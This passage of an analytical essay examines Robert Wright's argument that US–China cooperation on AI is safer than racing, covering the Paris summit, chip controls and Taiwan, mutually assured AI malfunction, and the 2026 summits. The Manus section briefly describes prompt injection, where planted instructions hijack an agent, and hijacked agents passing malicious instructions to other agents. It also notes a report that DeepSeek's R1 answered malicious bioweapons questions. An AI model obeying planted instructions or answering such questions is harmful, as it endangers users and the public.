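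Competition with Google therefore explains the product, and probably its name, better than competition with DeepSeek does. R1 may have affected the launch date, since Altman had promised in a post to bring releases forward, but he did not say which ones. Nonzero's staff named both rivals. Which rival mattered more is important to Wright's argument because an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not by itself stop OpenAI and Google from racing each other.

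### The Paris summit

Wright and Echols (2025) turned to governments in the next *Earthling*. *AI Accelerationism Goes Global* covered that week's AI summit in Paris, the third in a series that began in 2023 at Bletchley Park in Britain. The French hosts called it the "AI Action Summit", whereas the first had officially been the "AI Safety Summit".

Vice President JD Vance told the summit that discussions of new technology are often too risk-averse, and that AI "so clearly calls us to do precisely the opposite". Wright and Echols asked ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude for the opposite of "too risk-averse", and the answers included "reckless". They thought the other speakers were not very different from Vance. President Emmanuel Macron announced a large investment and said France was "back in the AI race", while Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised to cut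 red tape.

The summit's final statement called for AI safety but gave no details. Wright and Echols objected that it did not mention, for example, preventing people from using AI to make biological weapons. They thought this problem needed international rules because pandemics cross borders. The US and Britain refused to sign the statement, but the other 60 countries attending, including China, did.

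China's signature shows little about whether it would accept real limits on AI, because the statement required so little. The US and Britain may also have had different reasons for refusing to sign. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark, who had seen a leaked draft, said it seemed almost designed to antagonise the US by focusing on diversity and disinformation, and Britain by ignoring the risks of AI smarter than people.

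Wright and Echols did not connect any of this with R1 in the open part of the digest, and mentioned DeepSeek only in a separate item about self-driving cars. They traced the change of tone back to 2023, when Altman and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, were still calling for international regulation. The summit is good evidence that governments had become keener to move fast on AI, but not that R1 was the reason.

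### Did R1 change American policy?

Most of the policy seems to have come before the panic over R1. Biden tightened the chip controls just before leaving office. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1, and announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centres, later the same week. Also before the panic, on the day after the inauguration, Alexandr Wang, the head of the AI company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

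The idea of a US–China AI race is much older than R1. *Transformer* traces it to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, according to the *New Yorker*, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

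In March 2025, AI companies sent the White House suggestions for its AI Action Plan. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* found that OpenAI and Meta both used DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before it became famous. OpenAI asked the government to declare that training models on copyrighted work is legal, arguing that Chinese developers would use such work anyway. Meta opposed export controls on open models, saying the controls would let companies like DeepSeek set the world's standard.

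Anthropic instead used R1 to argue that the government should be able to test new models quickly, whether foreign or American. It reported that R1 had answered most of its questions about biological weapons, even when they were clearly malicious. Of the companies' arguments from R1, Anthropic's was the closest to Wright's worries.

Wright later told the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, in the podcast *"The God Test" AI as Cosmic Reckoning, with Robert Wright* (2026), that some people in Silicon Valley were using "but China" as "a convenient anti-regulatory talking point". He did not include Amodei among them, whom he considered "genuinely ideologically committed" to a contest between democracies and authoritarian states.

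R1 did not settle the administration's policy on chips either. Maginative's *Anthropic’s CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek’s Advances “Expected”* reports that two days after Trump's speech, Howard Lutnick, his nominee for commerce secretary, cited DeepSeek at a Senate hearing as a reason for stronger export controls and tariffs. But Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own, and the government later approved sales of the H200. Trump had also threatened tariffs of up to 100% on chips from Taiwan, where Nvidia's are made. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Meyer that this was "in clear tension" with building data centres quickly.

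R1 probably made it easier to argue for racing, though it is hard to know how much easier. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, continued in the direction Trump had chosen in January, with fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres and pressure on states not to write their own AI laws. Its opening line is that the US is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. A Chinese participant there said that line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

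## Why did Wright conclude that cooperation was safer than escalation?

Wright expected an AI race to make the world more dangerous even if America won it. His most concrete argument concerns Taiwan. He made it in what he called a "short video sermon", the free half of his 28 January 2025 post, and complained that the US foreign policy establishment hardly discussed the problem.

### Taiwan

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, recorded two months before R1's release, Wright explained the argument to the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz. It has four steps:

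1. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips in factories on the island.
2. A war would put those factories out of action, whoever won. American forces might bomb them while retreating. If the factories survived, the Dutch company that makes their most advanced equipment could stop supporting it.
3. While China could buy the chips, it stood to lose them by invading. The West stood to lose them too, so both sides had a reason to avoid war.
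4. The chip controls took away China's share. China now has less to lose, so the deterrent is weaker.

Wright imagined Chinese leaders reviewing every year whether to invade Taiwan. They would see that the US was sending Taiwan more weapons, that an invasion would not get easier, and that they cared less than before whether the factories survived. "You can't argue with the game theory here," he told Labenz. He also thought it possible that China would bomb the factories out of spite, but that was a separate point.

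The game theory is sound as far as it goes. Suppose Beijing weighs an invasion like this:

$$\text{net gain} = V - C - L$$

*V* is what China expects to gain from taking Taiwan, allowing for the chance of failure. *L* is the value of the advanced chips it would lose, and *C* is all its other losses. The controls shrink *L*, which makes invasion more attractive. But this shows only the direction of the change, and if *C* is huge, removing *L* hardly matters.

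There are good reasons to think *C* is huge. Beijing claimed Taiwan long before anyone made AI chips there, and for decades it did not invade, so something else must have deterred it. Wright accepted much of this. He told Labenz that China considers Taiwan a renegade province, and that war would bring heavy sanctions on its already troubled economy. He needed only the weaker claim that the controls removed one of several deterrents.

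The fourth step is also too simple, because China still depends on other Taiwanese chips. Labenz pointed out that a single car can contain thousands of chips, and that Taiwan makes many of the less advanced ones too. Wright replied, correctly, that many of those are low-performance chips, but a shortage of them would still be a serious loss if it stopped a country from building cars.

The controls have not completely cut China off from advanced chips either. Wright acknowledged that smugglers bring in Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. The podcast *AI, Honestly* reported in May 2026 that the US had cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 to ten Chinese companies, but that the sales had stalled. By Wright's logic, China has slightly more reason to keep the peace with every H200 it expects to receive from Taiwan.

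In March 2025 Wright raised a more alarming possibility, that China might want to disable TSMC's chip factories if the US was close to AGI and clearly ahead. Losing the chips would then benefit Beijing, because America would lose far more of them. Labenz had already discussed this with the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who asked why China hadn't already destroyed TSMC if its leaders believed what American AI executives believed about AGI, and answered that they didn't yet believe it. Two years later, AI is far more capable and China still hasn't attacked the factories. Either its leaders remain unconvinced or the other consequences of war are enough to deter them.

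### Mutually assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, whom Wright had asked about Deep Research a month earlier, thought fear of such attacks might keep the peace. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. They described what they called "mutually assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. If one country seems about to gain a decisive lead in AI, its rival may feel threatened enough to sabotage the leader's data centres, by cyberattack or more aggressive means. Because both countries know this, neither tries to get so far ahead.

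The name refers to mutually assured destruction, in which a nuclear power does not attack another because it expects to be destroyed in return. The paper's case is attractive because it doesn't require the two countries to trust each other. Each needs only to believe that the other could sabotage its AI and would do so if threatened. The paper also proposed ways to make the arrangement more stable.

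In *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*, Wright doubted that the arrangement could be stable even with those improvements. He thought its rules were vaguer than those of nuclear deterrence and that each side could more easily misread the other's actions. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but nobody has agreed how large a data centre or how capable a model must be to count as a bid for dominance.

His second objection was that the arrangement requires each government to know when its rival feels threatened. He thought the US had historically been very bad at this kind of cognitive empathy. His example was the chip controls, which all three authors supported. He suspected that China found them "more deeply threatening than American policy makers realize". If so, the US could provoke sabotage with a policy it considered defensive.

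Governments misread each other during the Cold War too, so the contrast with nuclear weapons is less sharp than Wright suggested. But another difference helps his case. A country can sabotage a data centre without expecting its own destruction, which makes the threat of sabotage easier to believe and more tempting to carry out.

Wright returned to the paper in his June 2026 interview with Alan Rozenshtein. People who expect AI to speed up its own development often think that a lead of two or three months could suddenly become overwhelming. Wright said he didn't know whether this was true, but that if both governments believed it, the one slightly behind would have a strong incentive to strike first, and both have nuclear weapons.

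### Manus and harm across borders

Wright also had an argument that would apply even if nobody feared losing the race. It appears in his 14 March 2025 article with Echols about Manus, a Chinese AI agent that could research shares or build a website by itself. Wright and Echols summarised the debate over whether Manus put China ahead as an exchange between an imaginary booster and sceptic. The sceptic pointed out that American products could already do these things separately, and that Manus relied on Anthropic's Claude for much of its work.

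Wright and Echols thought both sides had missed the important point, that Manus was poorly protected. Mowshowitz had found that it had no defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker takes over an AI agent by planting instructions that it reads and obeys. When Wright and Echols asked Claude about the dangers, its list included hijacked agents passing malicious instructions to other agents.

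The economist Tyler Cowen had observed that there was no clear way to keep a foreign-made agent out of American computers. Wright and Echols added that banning the use of such agents would not be enough, since the damage they do online can spread from anywhere. They therefore put AI agents in the same category as pandemics and cross-border pollution. They argued that countries would need new norms, binding agreements, some guaranteed transparency and perhaps even treaties, though the word "treaty" had almost vanished from American politics.

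Manus is an awkward example because it depended on an American model, so the US government could have reached it by regulating Anthropic. R1 would have been a better example, since nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Harm across borders also doesn't prove that a treaty would work. Countries have long dealt with foreign computer viruses mostly through better defences and policing.

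### When would both sides hold back?

Wright and Echols described a choice between cooperation, which they called "win-win", and a growing chance of disaster, which they called "lose-lose". But one country might also hold back while the other races. The table gives each outcome a made-up score, with the American score first. *T* is the score of a country that races alone.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
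|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 3, 3 (slower and safer AI for both) | 0, *T* (China gains a lead) |
| **US races** | *T*, 0 (the US gains a lead) | 1, 1 (more accidents and a risk of war) |

If *T* is 2, mutual restraint is stable because neither country gains by racing when it expects the other to hold back. But a country that expects its rival to race should race too, since 1 is better than 0. Distrust alone can therefore start a race that neither side wants.

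If *T* is 4, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a term Labenz used for US–China relations in his conversation with Wright. A belief that the winner will dominate the world raises *T*, while the danger of accidents at home and the threat of sabotage lower it.

Inspection can make restraint stable even when cheating is tempting. Suppose there is a probability *d* that the other country detects cheating early enough to start racing as well, which reduces the cheat's score to 1. Holding back is then at least as good as cheating if

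$$3 \geq d + (1-d)T, \quad \text{or} \quad d \geq \frac{T-3}{T-1}$$

Inspectors need to catch a third of cheating when *T* is 4 and 78% when *T* is 10. So an agreement becomes harder to sustain as both governments come to believe a decisive lead is within reach, which is a reason to negotiate early.

### Could anyone verify a deal?

Inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can find out what a data centre is computing. Wright told Rozenshtein that the necessary transparency was a much bigger challenge for AI than it had been for nuclear arms.

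In July 2026 Wright found an unexpected ally in Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst known as a China hawk. The US government had kept two powerful American models off the market while it assessed their risks. According to NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*, Harris reasoned that if it did this routinely, China could use the delays to catch up or get ahead. He concluded that the US would eventually need either a treaty or "sub-threshold warfare", meaning attacks on China's AI industry that stop short of open war. He thought a verifiable treaty would be "very hard" to achieve but had to be an option.

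Wright's own answer is what he calls "organic transparency". He thinks countries with deep economic, scientific and cultural ties learn a good deal about each other without formal inspections. He offers this as a supplement to formal monitoring, and it would probably help, since visiting scientists and business partners notice things. But a government that wanted to hide a training run could keep them away from it. Outsiders can already estimate the size of a large data centre, as Epoch AI did for Huawei's in Inner Mongolia, but knowing what runs inside would take access that neither government has offered.

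### Would Beijing want a deal, and keep it?

Amodei doubted that cooperation with China would work. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he said he understood that American officials had tried to discuss AI safety with China, which had shown little interest. He called relations between the two countries "Hobbesian international anarchy", with no authority above them to enforce a bargain. A law can bind OpenAI and Anthropic equally, but not an American and a Chinese company. He also thought China had a mixed record of keeping its climate commitments.

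He still wanted to try treaties, which he said might make things 10% safer, and "we should absolutely seize that 10%". He thought that only very strong evidence of danger to every country would achieve much more, and he urged people who wanted a pause to produce that evidence.

The 2024 talks in Geneva, the first official US–China dialogue on AI, support part of Amodei's account. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Wright could reasonably reply that the controls had hindered the talks, since he and Echols had argued that they made cooperation less likely. But the episode suggests that Beijing might treat safety mainly as a way to get chips. Carnegie's commentary recommended rejecting any "chips for safety" exchange.

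Amodei's deeper worry was what China would do with powerful AI. Wright told Rozenshtein that Americans rarely examine the assumption that China wants to impose its system on other countries, and he suspected them of projecting their own habits onto China. He pointed out that China had not invaded or bombed another country since 1979, while the US had done so repeatedly. That record is useful evidence, but it is a weak guide to what China would do with overwhelming power. Wright himself assumes, in his argument about Taiwan, that Beijing might start a major war if it had less to lose.

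### Does caution need a lead?

Amodei told ChinaTalk that the US could race and still be cautious if it was far enough ahead. With a two-year lead, it might spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, each would have to worry about both accidents and being dominated. Export controls appealed to him because they could widen the lead without making American companies hurry.

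This is the best argument against Wright, because it takes the danger of racing seriously. Its weakness is that America's lead was less than a year by Amodei's own estimate, so a six-month pause would use up most of it.

A lead might also help the US to bargain. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagined a coalition of democracies isolating its adversaries until they preferred to "give up competing with democracies" and share AI's benefits. Wright asked Labenz what this meant, and whether China would have to stop competing economically. Labenz compared the plan to an offer that China can't refuse, with unspecified terms. A government that expects such an offer has a strong motive to sabotage the coalition's AI before the offer arrives.

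Wright heard more objections in June 2026 from Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. In *The US-China AI Race* (Wright, 2026), they discussed whether a global pause was possible, then spent almost 12 minutes comparing MAIM with nuclear deterrence and less than four on a segment titled "The case against global AI governance". The programme notes don't include either man's arguments.

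### *The God Test*

Wright's book on AI and geopolitics, *The God Test* (2026), makes the case for cooperation on a much larger scale. He told Rozenshtein that the title refers mainly to the kind of test a god might set for humanity, in which people can be saved only if they behave better. He compares the arrival of AI with earlier turning points in the history of life, and thinks people can manage it only as a more cohesive global community. The book therefore ends by recommending mindfulness, one of several ways he suggests to become less tribal and better at cognitive empathy.

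In the book, Wright calls for "global governance", which he distinguishes from a centralised world government, and wants no more of it than the technology requires. He thinks the US and China could do much of the work between themselves. When companies object that regulation would slow them down, he would answer that this is "a feature, not a bug", because even successful AI will disrupt work, families and security faster than people can adapt.

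Rozenshtein replied that even extreme China hawks would like to cooperate if they could. The hard part is building institutions that make cooperation safe. Wright conceded that reorienting relations with China would not be easy. He thought a few separate agreements were possible despite hostility, as they had been with the Soviet Union, but would not be enough as AI advanced.

### The 2026 talks

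Official dialogue had resumed by then. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start talks on AI safety, at first mainly about stopping non-state groups from misusing AI. NonZero's *Trump's accidental triumph in Beijing* welcomed this. Wright expected the agenda to grow, though he named Trump's aversion to international governance as an obstacle. In July he called the dialogue one of the summit's "undercelebrated fruits".

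Trump hosted Xi in Washington in September. On the morning of 24 September, Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quoted Trump as wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is" and saying that China wanted the same. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" the next day, which would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) calls the same arrangement a dialogue on AI.

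The two governments also agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. This addresses one of Wright's objections to MAIM, because a government that can quickly explain an accident is less likely to have it mistaken for an attack. But the channel does not limit what either country builds. *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (Prescott, 2026) says the summit might be remembered as a "fatal blunder" in which both governments and the AI industry chose ceremony over action.

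Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, much as Wright had feared in May, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. They still agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how that would work.

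Wright has no readily available comment on the September or November meetings. His writing from May and July suggests that he would welcome the talks and want them to go much further. But the talks also count against one of his claims. The new American rule on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and they talked about AI anyway. Chip controls evidently don't prevent dialogue, though they may still make Beijing less willing to accept limits or inspections.
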